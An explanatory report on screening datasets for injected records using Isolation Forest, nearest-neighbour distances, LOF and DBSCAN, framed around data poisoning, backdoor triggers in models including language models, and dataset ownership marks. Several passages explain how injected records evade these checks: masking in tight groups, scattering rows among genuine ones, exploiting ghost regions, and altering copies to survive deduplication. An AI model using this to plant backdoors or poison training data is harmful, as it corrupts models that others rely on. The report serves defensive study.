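# Outlier and dense-cluster detection as defences against injected samples in a dataset

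## What is an injected record, and who looks for one?

A machine-learning model learns from a dataset, a collection of records such as table rows, photographs or passages of text. An injected record is one that somebody has added to the dataset to influence or mark the models trained on it. The original records are called genuine.

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, raised a spam filter's error rate from 3% to 24% by adding hostile records amounting to 3% of a collection of emails. People who train models therefore have good reason to search their data for injected records. People who have stolen a dataset also have a motive to search it. Both can use two simple tests, neither of which needs an example of an injected record. An outlier check flags records that lie unusually far from the rest, or that are unusually easy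 to separate from them. A dense-cluster check flags records that lie unusually close to one another.

### Records as points

Records can be "far" from or "close" to each other once each one is treated as a point. Suppose a lender keeps a table of eight past borrowers, numbered 1 to 8 below, and someone slips in the four rows lettered A to D.

| Row | Income ($ thousand) | Debt ($ thousand) | Label | Distance to nearest other row |
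|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 24 | defaulted | 5.7 |
| 2 | 34 | 20 | defaulted | 5.7 |
| 3 | 38 | 27 | defaulted | 5.7 |
| 4 | 42 | 31 | defaulted | 5.7 |
| 5 | 52 | 12 | repaid | 6.7 |
| 6 | 58 | 9 | repaid | 6.7 |
| 7 | 63 | 15 | repaid | 7.8 |
| 8 | 70 | 11 | repaid | 8.1 |
| A | 190 | 85 | defaulted | 141.0 |
| B | 48 | 20 | defaulted | 1.0 |
| C | 49 | 20 | defaulted | 1.0 |
| D | 48 | 21 | defaulted | 1.0 |

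Income and debt are the features, and the label is what the model learns to predict. If we plot income on the horizontal axis of a graph and debt on the vertical axis, each row becomes a point on a plane called the feature space. Distance is measured in a straight line, so rows 1 and 2, which differ by 4 in both income and debt, are √(4² + 4²) ≈ 5.7 apart. A table with thirty feature columns works the same way, with thirty terms under the root. Photographs and text don't come with feature columns, so screeners usually run each item through a trained model and measure distances between the intermediate lists of numbers it computes.

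All four injected rows stand out in the last column of the table, though injected rows are rarely this easy to spot in real data. Each genuine borrower's nearest neighbour is between 5.7 and 8.1 away. Row A's is more than 140 away, while rows B, C and D are very close to one another.

### Two reasons to inject

The first reason is poisoning, which means injecting or altering training data to harm or control the resulting model. According to the US standards institute NIST (2025), the first known case was a 2006 attack on software that generated signatures for computer worms. Some poisoning makes a model worse overall. In one early attack that NIST describes, researchers added spam messages containing many words from ordinary mail to a spam filter's training data, and the retrained filter began to block ordinary mail. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) describes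 a narrower kind, backdoor poisoning, in which the injector plants records containing a hidden trigger, such as a small patch in an image or a rare word. The trained model behaves normally until the trigger appears, and then gives the answer the injector chose.

Injectors have plenty of openings, because so much training data comes from strangers. Lists of web images, for instance, point to addresses whose owners sometimes let them lapse. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, cite a demonstration that someone could have controlled 0.01% of the image collection LAION-400M by buying up expired domains. That sounds negligible, but 0.01% of 400 million is 40,000 images. At Microsoft, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026), in *Trained to betray*, warn that poisoned datasets can lead to an attacker's code running on a victim's machine by way of a hijacked coding agent. Amateurs are at it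 too. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) describes a Reddit forum on data poisoning with 46,000 followers, and a campaign after which DuckDuckGo's AI search summary announced that Donald Trump had died of rabies. (A search summary can pick up false text straight from the web, so that episode may have involved no training at all.)

The second reason to inject records is to prove theft. Mapmakers used to draw streets that did not exist, so a rival map that included one was plainly a copy. A model does not display its training data as a map displays streets, so a dataset's owner needs records that change the model's answers. These records serve as an ownership mark, and the technique often comes directly from poisoning. *Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking* (2026) describes a procedure in which the owner mixes a small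 proportion of samples containing a trigger into the dataset before releasing it. Later, the owner sends a suspect model the same queries with and without the trigger and compares the outputs. Tang, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Did You Train on My Dataset?*, found that marking 1% of the samples was enough. A mark may also have to identify one owner among many, so *RaMark* (2026), a scheme for tables, includes a test with 100,000 simulated owners, each with a different mark.

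In a recent lawsuit, Reddit (2025) cited a planted post similar to an ownership mark, alleging that it had caught the AI search company Perplexity with "the digital equivalent of marked bills". According to PPC Land's *Perplexity denies training AI models as Cloudflare documents stealth crawlers*, the complaint says that only Google's search engine could crawl the post and that Perplexity's answer engine produced its content within hours. Perplexity replied that it does not train models on content. Even if the allegation is right, the post is evidence of copying into search results, not of training.

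Poisoning and ownership marks are technically very similar, but the honest party plays a different role in each. In this report, the injector is whoever adds the records, and the screener is whoever searches for them. With poisoning, the injector is an attacker and the screener is an honest trainer trying to protect a model. With an ownership mark, the injector is the rightful owner and the screener is a thief trying to clean a stolen copy. Better detection helps both the trainer and the thief, so a finding that outlier detection misses most injected records is bad for the trainer but good for the owner.

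Owners take seriously the possibility that a thief will look for injected records. In *SoK*, a survey of ways to audit datasets for copying, Du, Zhou and colleagues (2024) treat stealth as a main criterion for a mark, meaning that a thief cannot easily detect the marked samples and filter them out before training. Wu, Huang and Tung (2024), who present an ownership mark for tables called LDSS in *From Zero to Hero*, assume a thief who holds the entire marked table and knows how the method works. The simplest marks do badly against such a thief. In *Dataset Ownership in the Era of Large Language Models*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) note that marks often rely on mislabelled records, which anomaly detection may find.

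### What the screener has to go on

A trainer who gathers data from the web or from volunteers receives genuine and injected records together, with no list of which are injected. The thief is in much the same position, since the owner keeps the unmarked original and releases only the marked version. Both usually use unsupervised methods, which rely only on how the data is arranged and need no records already sorted into injected and genuine.

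Some researchers assume that the screener has a little more to work with. *SCR* (2026), a method for finding backdoor images, assumes a screener who does not know whether anyone has poisoned the data, how heavily, or with what kind of attack, but who has a small set of records known to be clean. Building such a set takes work, because somebody has to examine every image, and Han and colleagues list defences that need anywhere from 100 to 10,000 verified images. Inspection can also fail. In a study they cite, 48 professional annotators inspected images produced by 16 attacks and missed over 86% of the poisoned images in which the attacker had altered the picture and left the label correct. A contaminated reference set misleads the method that relies on it. For one detector in the same study, a single poisoned image among 100 supposedly clean ones pushed performance below that of random selection.

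Working without a reference set also has a drawback. Han and colleagues observe that methods that assume nothing tend to discard large amounts of clean data in order to catch the poison. They are promoting their own detector, which relies on verified examples, but the complaint is fair because clean records can also be unusual.

### Too far or too close

Koh and colleagues give the basic intuition that records resembling the clean data will hardly change what the model learns. An attacker therefore wants records that differ from the clean data somehow, even though a check might find them.

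The easiest way for an injected record to differ from genuine ones is to lie far from them. A crude model might compare a new applicant's income with the average incomes of past defaulters and past repayers, and pick the closer group. In the lender's genuine rows, defaulters average $36,000 and repayers about $61,000. Adding row A alone raises the defaulters' average to about $67,000, above the repayers'. The model then predicts that better-paid applicants will default.

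Attackers who aim only to do damage also end up injecting outliers. *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection* (Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2018) studied attacks that adjust the injected records step by step to make a classifier's error as large as possible. Because the only limit was that each record's values had to be possible, the records drifted well away from the genuine data, and outlier detection could remove them. Attacks that only flipped labels did less damage to an unprotected model, but they were much harder to detect and did more damage than the optimised attacks once a filter was in place.

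Injected records may be grouped to influence models that classify a new case by its nearest neighbours, because a single injected record would be outvoted. Consider an applicant with an income of $51,000 and a debt of $17,000, and a model that takes the majority label among the three nearest rows. On genuine data those are rows 5, 6 and 7, and the answer is "repaid". Adding row B doesn't change the answer, because two repayers still outvote it. Adding C and D as well makes all three nearest rows injected, so the answer becomes "defaulted", yet the defaulters' average income rises only to about $41,000. A tight group can therefore change the model's answers in one small region while leaving the overall statistics nearly unchanged, which suits an ownership mark or a backdoor very well.

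In language models, both repetition and oddness can make an injected passage easier to detect after training. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, hid made-up passages in books, trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters on those books, and tested whether they could tell that it had seen the passages. They scored the test by AUC, the chance that it ranks a passage the model has seen above one it has not, so 0.5 is guesswork. Passages repeated 100 times left no detectable trace, but passages of 100 tokens (words or word fragments) repeated 1,000 times reached 0.748. Among the long, heavily repeated passages, the score rose from roughly 0.65 for predictable text to 0.8 for surprising text. The most effective traps were therefore both heavily repeated and unusual, so either dense-cluster detection or outlier detection could expose them.

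Exact copies are the extreme case of records lying too close together, with zero distance between them, and ordinary deduplication can delete them even if no one suspects a trap. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) reports a partial solution. Replacing 4 of the 100 tokens in each copy made deduplication highly unlikely to remove it and lowered the average AUC only from 0.90 to 0.87.

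The two signals also interfere with each other. If half a dozen other rows lay at almost the same spot as row A, each row in the group would have a close neighbour, and an outlier check based on nearest neighbours would pass them all. Koh and colleagues exploited this weakness against filters. A dense-cluster check is meant to find such groups, so there is a case for running both checks.

### Counting hits and misses

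We need a larger table to judge how well a check works. Suppose a dataset has 100 genuine records, an injector adds 10, and the screener runs an outlier check that flags 11 of the 110 records.

| | Injected | Genuine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 95 | 99 |
| Total | 10 | 100 | 110 |

The injection ratio is the number of injected records divided by the number of genuine ones, here 10/100, or 10%. Contamination is the share of all records that the screener sets the detector to flag, here 11/110, also 10%. Despite its name, contamination is the screener's guess at how dirty the data is, not a measurement, so a detector with contamination set at 10% will flag a tenth of the records even in a clean table.

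Recall is the share of injected records that the check flags, here 6 of 10, or 60%. Precision is the share of flagged records that are injected, here 6 of 11, or 55%. The false positive rate is the share of genuine records that the check flags, here 5 of 100, or 5%.

Precision depends heavily on how rare the injected records are. *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* (Anand, 2026) puts the number of poisoned files needed to mislead a large language model at fewer than 300. If 250 such files are mixed with 100,000 genuine ones, a check with the same 60% recall and 5% false positive rate catches 150 injected files but also flags 5,000 genuine ones, so precision falls from 55% to about 3%.

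Published results vary widely on these measures. *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks* (2026) reports that, on a system that recognises spoken commands, a filter typically removed over 97% of poisoned samples and at most 8% of benign ones. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a test in which 100 poisoned examples, written to resemble ordinary mathematics training data, were mixed with 5,040 benign ones. Most of the filters caught none of the poisoned examples. The best had an F1 score of 0.378, where F1 combines precision and recall into one number with a maximum of 1.

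That second test even favoured the filters slightly, because the experimenters knew that 2% of the examples were poisoned and set the filters to flag that share. Someone screening a real dataset doesn't know this proportion, and *TraceGuard* (2026) argues that the share to remove must therefore be worked out separately for each dataset.

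## How does an Isolation Forest pick out unusual records?

An Isolation Forest can find Row A, which lies far from every other row in the lender's table, without measuring any distances. It scores each record by how few random splits it takes to separate that record from the others. Fei Tony Liu, Kai Ming Ting and Zhi-Hua Zhou introduced the method in 2008 and extended it in 2012. *Theoretical Investigation on Inductive Bias of Isolation Forest* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes it as usually the first choice for detecting anomalies, though Zhou also co-wrote that paper.

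Suppose we pick a random income between the table's lowest, $30,000, and its highest, $190,000, and divide the rows at that value. The gap between row A and the next-richest borrower covers $120,000 of that $160,000 range, so this cut leaves row A alone three times out of four. A borrower in the middle of the table has close neighbours on both sides, so isolating that borrower takes several cuts.

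### Growing the trees

The full algorithm repeats such cuts many times:

1. Draw a random subsample of the dataset, usually 256 records.
2. Choose a column at random, then a random value between the subsample's lowest and highest in that column. Records below the value go to one side and the rest go to the other.
3. Split each side again with a new random column and value, and continue until every record is alone or the tree reaches a depth limit.
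4. Grow more trees, usually 100 in all, each from a fresh subsample.
5. Pass every record in the dataset down every tree, count the splits it goes through, and average the counts.

A record's path length is the number of splits it goes through in one tree. In an example from the 2008 paper, reproduced in Hîji's *Anomaly Detection Isolation Forest*, an ordinary point takes 12 splits to isolate and an outlying one takes 4.

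The depth limit is the base-2 logarithm of the subsample size, rounded up, which is 8 for 256 records. The limit saves time, because a screener doesn't need the exact path length of a very ordinary record. If several records are still together at the limit, the algorithm adds an estimate of the remaining splits to their path length.

A single tree's result depends heavily on chance, so the algorithm averages over many trees. Zheng and colleagues proved that this average approaches a fixed value as the number of trees grows. Cortes writes in *An Introduction to Isolation Forests* that using more than 100 trees can improve results slightly.

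Zheng and colleagues also found an exact formula for that value when the table has one column and the trees are grown from all the data with no depth limit. With the records sorted, the value is the sum, over every gap between neighbouring values, of the gap's width divided by the distance from the record being scored to the gap's far edge. Each fraction is the chance that a cut lands in that gap before any cut lands between the gap and the record.

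For row A and the eight genuine incomes, the gap next to row A contributes 120/120 = 1, the next gap contributes 7/127 ≈ 0.06, and the total is about 1.3 splits. The genuine rows need between 3.4 and 4.7. No such formula is known for several columns, and averaging the one-column answers can give a slightly wrong result. In an example with two columns and four points, Zheng and colleagues got 492/288 splits for one point by averaging, when the true figure was 491/288.

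### Turning path lengths into scores

Trees grown from more records are deeper, so a path length means little until we compare it with what is normal for a tree of that size. The algorithm makes the comparison with this formula:

s(x, n) = 2^(−E[h(x)] / c(n)), where c(n) = 2H(n − 1) − 2(n − 1)/n

- x is the record, and s(x, n) is its anomaly score, between 0 and 1.
- n is the number of records in each subsample.
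- h(x) is the path length of x in one tree, and E[h(x)] is its average over all the trees.
- H(n − 1) is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(n − 1), which is roughly ln(n − 1) + 0.5772.
- c(n) is the typical path length for n records. The formula comes from computer science, where it gives the average length of an unsuccessful search in a binary search tree, a structure with the same shape.

With subsamples of 256, H(255) is about 6.12, so the typical path length, c(256), is about 10.2. A record with that average path length scores 0.5, and more unusual records score higher. An average path of 4 gives a score of 2^(−4/10.2) ≈ 0.76, and an average path of 12 gives about 0.44.

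A record can have a path length of about 12 in a tree that stops at depth 8. If it reaches the limit together with ten others, the algorithm adds c(11) (about 4.0) to the 8 to account for the splits that the tree never made.

### Contamination sets a quota

A score ranks the records but doesn't determine how many to flag. The screener usually decides that by setting the contamination, which is the share of training records to flag. scikit-learn's *IsolationForest*, the manual page for a widely used Python version, lists the allowed values as anything above 0 and up to 0.5. The software then sets the threshold so that it flags that share.

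A setting of 0.05 therefore flags about 5% of the records, even in a clean dataset. It can also flag too few. If a dataset of 12,000 records contains 2,000 injected ones, the same setting flags only 600 records, so recall can't exceed 30% however good the ranking is.

Many users never change the default settings. Before version 0.22, scikit-learn flagged a tenth of the data by default. It now flags every record that scores above 0.5, the threshold used in the 2008 paper, so the number flagged depends on how the data are distributed. A score above 0.5 means that a record's path is shorter than is typical for a tree of that size, which will be true of many genuine records. In another library, Seldon's *Source code for alibi_detect.od.isolationforest* has a function that sets the threshold so that 95% of records count as normal, unless the user specifies otherwise.

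### Groups of similar records

An Isolation Forest works best on outliers that are alone. Suppose an injector replaces row A with five similar rows, with incomes $1,000 apart from $188,000 to $192,000. By the one-column formula, the middle three need 4.1 to 4.3 splits on average. Rows 1 and 8, the poorest and richest genuine borrowers, need only 3.6 and 3.5, so a screener working down the ranking would flag both before those three injected rows.

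In masking, outliers are harder to detect because they lie close together. A cut through the gap separates the whole group from the genuine records, but the tree then needs more cuts to separate the group's members from one another. Zheng and colleagues calculated how large the gap must be, in one column, for every member of such a group to have a shorter path than every genuine record. The required gap grows with the square of the number of records in the group, so doubling the group's size requires a gap about four times as large.

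Subsampling reduces masking because each tree contains fewer of the clustered outliers. Suppose 500 of a dataset's 100,000 records form a tight group far from the rest. A subsample of 256 contains 1.3 of them on average, and about 86% of subsamples contain two or fewer. A tree can isolate so small a number in a few splits. Group members left out of the subsample then follow nearly the same short path when the algorithm scores them.

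Subsampling also reduces swamping, in which genuine records are flagged because they lie near outliers. With fewer records sampled, the gaps around the boundary between outliers and genuine data are wider. A random cut is then more likely to separate an outlier from its genuine neighbours than to leave some of those neighbours with it. An Isolation Forest can do better with a few hundred records per tree than with all of them, although most statistical methods improve with more data.

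However, subsampling does not much change the group's share of the data. If the group makes up a tenth of the dataset, each subsample of 256 contains about 26 of its members, and they can still mask one another. *On Detecting Clustered Anomalies Using SCiForest* (Liu, Ting and Zhou, 2010) introduced a variant called SCiForest, which targets such groups by choosing its cuts more carefully.

Outliers in the middle of the data are also harder to isolate than outliers at the edge. In a single column, a record beyond the end of the genuine range needs one well-placed cut, but a record between two genuine clusters needs a cut on each side. Zheng and colleagues found that the gap needed around a central record grows with the square root of the number of genuine records. For a lone record at the edge, the gap needed depends on how evenly the genuine records are spaced, not on how many there are.

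### Empty regions that look normal

Each cut in the original algorithm uses only one column. On a graph of income against debt, the cuts are all vertical or horizontal lines, and they can make empty parts of the graph look normal.

In the lender's genuine rows, defaulters have low incomes and high debts, and repayers have higher incomes and low debts. Suppose an injected row has an income of $61,000 and a debt of $26,000, a combination unlike that of any genuine borrower. Its income is typical of repayers and its debt is typical of defaulters, so it lies directly above the repayers and level with the defaulters. The vertical cuts that divide the repayers also run through the empty space above them, and the horizontal cuts that divide the defaulters also run through the empty space beside them. The injected row goes through many of these cuts, so it gets a long path, as a row inside a dense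 group would.

Hariri, Carrasco Kind and Brunner (2018), in *Extended Isolation Forest*, mapped the scores across such graphs. With two round clusters at opposite corners of a square, they found two "ghost" clusters at the empty corners, where a real anomaly would most likely pass as normal. Even a single round cluster had bands of misleadingly low scores stretching from it along both axes. The points (4, 0) and (3, 3) are about equally far from a cluster centred on (0, 0), but (4, 0) lies in one of those bands and goes through many more cuts.

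An Isolation Forest can give an ordinary score to an injected record whose values are each ordinary but never occur together in the genuine data. Checking one column at a time wouldn't expose the record either.

### Columns without numbers

A random cut falls between a column's lowest and highest values, so it can't be applied directly to a column such as "purpose of loan", whose categories have no order. In the doctoral thesis *Anomaly detection using isolation*, Liu (2011) lists categorical data among the method's possible extensions. Without a version that handles categories directly, a screener has to convert them into numbers, and the choice of conversion affects the scores.

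Numbering the categories gives them a meaningless order. If car loans are 1, home loans 2 and boat loans 3, separating home loans from the others takes two cuts in that column, while separating car loans takes an average of one and a half, only because home loans have the middle number.

The usual alternative gives each category its own column of zeros and ones. This removes the false order but adds many columns. If a table has 5 numeric columns and a loan-purpose column with 50 categories, the conversion produces 55 columns, and about nine in ten of the random splits at the top of a tree will use a loan-purpose column. Unusual incomes and debts then have much less influence on the score.

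### Tilting the cuts

To avoid the ghost regions, Hariri and colleagues proposed Extended Isolation Forest, which makes each cut at a random angle instead of parallel to an axis. At each split, the algorithm draws a random direction **n** and a random point **p** within the range of the remaining records. A record **x** goes to one side if (**x** − **p**) · **n** ≤ 0 and to the other if not. With two columns the cut is a sloping line, and with more columns it is a tilted plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent.

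Another remedy keeps the straight cuts but rotates the data. *Detecting Anomalies Using Rotated Isolation Forest* (Monemizadeh and Kiani, 2025) describes a method that randomly rotates each tree's subsample before building the tree. Each tree still produces bands, but their direction differs from tree to tree, so they largely average out. Hariri and colleagues had also tried rotation but rejected it as cumbersome for tables with many columns. Monemizadeh and Kiani avoid this problem by extracting a rotation from a random square matrix with QR decomposition, a standard technique that works for any number of columns.

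Unlike the original, both remedies are sensitive to the scale of each column. A straight cut uses one column at a time, so it makes no difference whether the lender records income in dollars or thousands of dollars. A tilted cut adds columns together, so a column with a much wider range can dominate unless the screener rescales it first. Extended Isolation Forest also makes some random cuts that miss the data and leave every record on the same side, which Hîji explains happens more often as the number of columns grows. A later version, Generalized Isolation Forest, avoids this by choosing the cut only from the range that the records cover.

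Tilting helps greatly on artificial data designed to show the problem. Hariri and colleagues trained both versions on 2,000 points in two clusters, then added 200 anomalies. Extended Isolation Forest raised the AUC (the chance that an anomaly outscores a normal point) from 0.869 to 0.999. A summary measure of precision across recall levels rose from 0.303 to 0.997, so the original's ranking would have produced many false alarms.

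Gains on real data are smaller. Both papers tested the four datasets below, and the figures are AUCs.

| Dataset | Original, Hariri and colleagues | Extended, same tests | Original, Monemizadeh and Kiani | Extended, same tests | Rotated, same tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardio | 0.888 | 0.915 | 0.846 | 0.849 | 0.895 |
| Ionosphere | 0.850 | 0.913 | 0.807 | 0.821 | 0.882 |
| Mammography | 0.859 | 0.862 | 0.798 | 0.796 | 0.801 |
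| Satellite | 0.714 | 0.778 | 0.700 | 0.712 | 0.731 |

Monemizadeh and Kiani found that the extended version beat the original on six of the nine datasets in their main comparison, and the rotated version beat it on eight. They also tested nine tables with 50 to 501 columns. The rotated version came first on every one, but its AUCs ranged from 0.51 to 0.76, so on some it was barely better than guessing.

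AUC normally depends on the whole ranking, so contamination shouldn't affect it, but Monemizadeh and Kiani's figures in these comparisons look as if they come from the final yes-or-no flags. In one test with three anomalies, the extended version caught two and scored an AUC of 0.83, which is what the flags alone would give. They also chose a different contamination for each method. On a network dataset called Http, with 2,213 anomalies among 567,467 records, they set it at 20% for the original and 10% for the extended version, and the best runs scored 0.902 and 0.952. Any detector would get exactly those scores if it flagged every anomaly and enough normal records to reach 20% or 10%. The difference between the two best runs therefore probably comes from the contamination settings, which also favoured the rotated version, set at only 5%.

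The two papers also disagree about the space between two clusters. Hariri and colleagues praise the extended version for giving that space higher scores than the clusters. Monemizadeh and Kiani find a new ghost region there, and in their test with three anomalies between the clusters, the original version caught all three. Both observations may be right, because scores between the clusters can be higher than inside them and still too low to flag anything.

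Cortes (2021), in *Isolation forests*, kept the tilted cuts but replaced path length with scores based on how crowded each branch of the tree is. On a dataset called Waveform-1, one such score raised the AUC from 0.762 to 0.852, a larger gain than tilting achieved on any of the four datasets above. The same score slightly lowered the AUC on a dataset of thyroid patients. Xu, Pang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Isolation Forest for Anomaly Detection*, also tried to fix the straight cuts, by passing the data through neural networks before cutting it. *Extended Isolation Forest with feature sensitivities* (2026) describes a version that lets users make the forest more sensitive to unusual values in chosen columns, which could help a screener who already suspects where an injector has interfered.

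On present evidence, a screener with numeric data has good reason to try a tilted or rotated version, especially if the data forms several clusters, but should expect a modest gain. The evidence comes mostly from tests by the inventors of each version, and the anomalies in those tests are often rare categories. In the Satellite data, for example, Cortes explains that the "outliers" are the three least common types of land, one of which is cotton fields. An injector, by contrast, can choose where to put each record to avoid detection.

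## What do distances between neighbouring records reveal?

A screener can check for both outliers and dense clusters using each record's k-nearest-neighbour distance, which is the distance to its k-th closest record. With k = 1, this is the last column of the lender's table, where row A scored 141 and rows B, C and D scored 1. Flagging the largest values checks for outliers, since those records have few others nearby, and flagging the smallest checks for records packed closely together.

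In 2000, Ramaswamy, Rastogi and Shim's *Efficient Algorithms for Mining Outliers from Large Data Sets* proposed ranking records by this distance and declaring the top n to be outliers. An earlier definition had required the user to guess a suitable distance in advance. The same measure can also point to dense clusters, because *CDF Transform-and-Shift* (2018) explains that the distance is a stand-in for density, with lower values meaning higher density.

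### A planted group of twelve

Suppose 400 genuine rows form a 20-by-20 grid, spaced 1 unit apart. An injector adds a block of twelve rows, spaced 0.1 units apart, 3 units beyond the middle of one side. The table below gives the distances for this block and for two looser arrangements of the same twelve rows.

| Rows | Distance to 10th nearest | Distance to 15th nearest |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine, inside the grid | 2.0 | 2.2–2.8 |
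| Genuine, along the sides | 2.2 | 3.0–3.2 |
| Genuine, at the four corners | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Injected, 0.1 apart | 0.2–0.3 | 3.5–3.7 |
| Injected, 1 apart | 2.2–3.2 | 3.6–5.4 |
| Injected, one by one between genuine rows | 1.6 | 2.1 |

At k = 10, the ten nearest neighbours of each of the twelve rows in the tight block are all other injected rows. An outlier check therefore ranks these twelve as the most normal rows in the dataset, so masking occurs again, and here it hides all twelve. A dense-cluster check uses the same ranking in reverse and flags them first.

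Each injected row has only eleven companions, so at k = 15 its nearest neighbours include four genuine rows on the far side of the gap. The injected rows' distances jump to about 3.6, and only the four corner rows score higher. A screener who flags the top 16 rows catches the whole group, with the corners as the only false positives. A dense-cluster check at k = 15 fails, because 3.6 is not a small distance. An outlier check needs a k at least as large as the group, which here has 12 rows, and a dense-cluster check needs a smaller k, so a screener who runs both should use a different k for each.

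Spreading the injected rows until they are 1 apart removes the crowding, and their distances at k = 10 overlap with those of genuine rows. The gap remains, so the outlier check at k = 15 still catches them. If the injector instead places each row alone between genuine rows, both signals almost disappear. The remaining difference between 1.6 and 2.0 would be hard to notice in real data, which is much less regular than a grid.

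Some detectors use the average distance to the k nearest records instead of the distance to the k-th. In this example, that change undoes the benefit of k = 15. Records in the tight block average about 1.0, because eleven of their fifteen distances are tiny, while a typical genuine row averages about 1.6. Jiang and Zhou (2026), in *Simple KNN-Based Outlier Detection Achieves Robust Clustering*, noticed the same weakness and proposed leaving out the nearest z distances, where z is the number of outliers the screener expects, so that injected records can't lower one another's totals.

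### Comparing a record with its neighbours

Genuine data is rarely evenly spaced, so a distance between neighbours that is normal in one region may be suspicious in another. In *LOF*, Breunig, Kriegel and colleagues describe a dataset with 400 records in a sparse cluster, 100 in a dense one, and a stray record just outside the dense cluster. If the stray is closer to the dense cluster than the records in the sparse cluster are to one another, no single distance threshold can flag it without also flagging many of those records.

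Their solution, the Local Outlier Factor or LOF, compares each record's density with the density around its neighbours:

1. Find the k nearest neighbours of each record p, and its k-nearest-neighbour distance.
2. For each neighbour o, take the larger of two numbers: the distance from p to o, and o's own k-nearest-neighbour distance. This is the reachability distance, and it stops very small gaps from having too much influence.
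3. Average the reachability distances over p's neighbours and divide 1 by the result. This gives p's local density.
4. Divide the average local density of the neighbours by p's local density. This ratio is the LOF.

A record deep inside a cluster has an LOF close to 1, whether the cluster is dense or sparse. If a record's average reachability distance is 2 and that of each of its neighbours is 0.5, the record's local density is 0.5, its neighbours' local density is 2, and its LOF is 4.

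LOF does poorly on the twelve injected rows. At k = 10 they are compared only with one another, so they score about 1. At k = 15 they still score only about 1.1, while genuine rows at the corners of the grid score about 1.2. Eleven of each injected row's fifteen neighbours are other injected rows with the same low density, which pulls the ratio towards 1. Plain distance works better here because the genuine rows are evenly spaced.

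A screener cannot find dense clusters by looking for low LOF scores, because a tight group scores about 1, like any other cluster. The local density from step 3 is more useful for this.

### Growing clusters from crowded records

*A Density-Based Algorithm for Discovering Clusters in Large Spatial Databases with Noise* (Ester, Kriegel and colleagues, 1996) introduced DBSCAN, which finds whole groups instead of scoring records one at a time. The user chooses a radius (Eps) and a minimum count (MinPts). A record is a core point if at least MinPts records, including itself, lie within Eps of it. DBSCAN starts a cluster at any core point, adds every record within Eps, and repeats this step from each new core point until the cluster stops growing. Records within Eps of a core point that are not core points themselves form the cluster's border. DBSCAN labels all remaining records as noise.

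With MinPts at 10, the result for the planted group depends on the radius:

- At Eps = 0.5, the twelve injected rows form the only cluster, and all 400 genuine rows are noise.
- At Eps = 2.5, there are two clusters, one of 400 rows and one of 12.
- At Eps = 3.5, the radius is wider than the gap, so the two merge and the group disappears.

A screener would find the injected rows at either of the smaller settings. At 0.5 the rows stand out because they are crowded together, and at 2.5 because they form an unusually small cluster.

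To choose the radius, Ester and colleagues plot the k-nearest-neighbour distances from largest to smallest and look for the point where noise ends and the sparsest real cluster begins. A screener looking for planted groups would study the smallest distances instead. In the example at k = 10, the curve stays between 3.0 and 2.0 for 400 rows, then drops to 0.3 for the last twelve.

DBSCAN applies one radius to the whole dataset, so it has trouble when genuine clusters differ in density. A radius that suits a sparse region can merge a planted group with a dense region nearby. Ester and colleagues suggest rerunning the algorithm inside the merged cluster with a higher MinPts.

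### Four types of anomaly

The examples so far differ in two ways. An anomaly can be global, meaning far from all the genuine data, or local, meaning unusual only compared with the records around it. Anomalies can also be scattered or clustered.

| | Scattered | Clustered |
|---|---|---|
| **Global** | A lone record far from everything, such as row A | A tight group far from everything, such as the planted twelve |
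| **Local** | A lone record just outside a dense cluster | A tight group just outside a genuine cluster |

The k-nearest-neighbour distance suits global scattered anomalies, and LOF was designed for local scattered ones. Both are less reliable when anomalies form clusters. In *Adaptive Anomaly Detection using Isolation Forest*, Ting (2010) placed 150 anomalies well away from 1,850 normal records and then made the anomalous cluster progressively tighter. With k = 5, ranking by k-nearest-neighbour distance had an AUC of 0.99 when the two clusters were equally spread out. When the anomalous cluster was ten times tighter, the AUC was 0.12, much worse than guessing. Reversing that ranking, as a dense-cluster check does, would have given an AUC of about 0.88.

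Ting calls this weakness a loophole for fraudsters, who might make a burst of similar transactions so that each one looks less unusual.

Local clustered anomalies are the hardest type to detect because they are dense and close to genuine records. Liu and Ting built SCiForest, a variant of Isolation Forest, to find them. It measures neither distance nor density, so density alone doesn't prevent it from detecting a group. They report that it separates clustered anomalies from normal records even when the two are very close, and that it still detects scattered anomalies.

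SCiForest differs from the original in how it chooses its cuts. It tries several random directions, each combining more than one column, and measures where every record falls along each direction. It then looks for the cut that leaves the records on each side as similar as possible. The measure is

gain = (σ(all) − average of σ(left) and σ(right)) / σ(all)

where σ is the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out a set of values is.

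Together, the eight genuine incomes and the five injected ones of $188,000 to $192,000 have a standard deviation of about $69,700. A cut through the gap leaves standard deviations of $13,600 among the genuine incomes and $1,400 among the injected ones, for a gain of 0.89. Cutting off the poorest borrower gains only 0.50, and cutting through the middle of the injected group gains about 0.54. SCiForest would therefore separate the injected group first, and because the group is small, isolating its rows would take few further cuts. The original Isolation Forest chooses its cuts at random, so masking hid three of the injected rows.

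### Choosing k

The right k was easy to find in the planted example because the size of the group was known, but a real screener won't know that size. Ting adds that a dataset may contain several groups of different sizes, and that their sizes can change from one sample to the next, so no fixed k will suit them all.

A screener can choose k by deciding how large a suspicious group may be. *Anomaly Detection in High Dimensional Data* (2019) presents a detector called stray, which sets k to 10 and treats a cluster with fewer than k records as a possible anomaly and anything larger as ordinary. A cluster of twelve planted records would therefore pass as ordinary.

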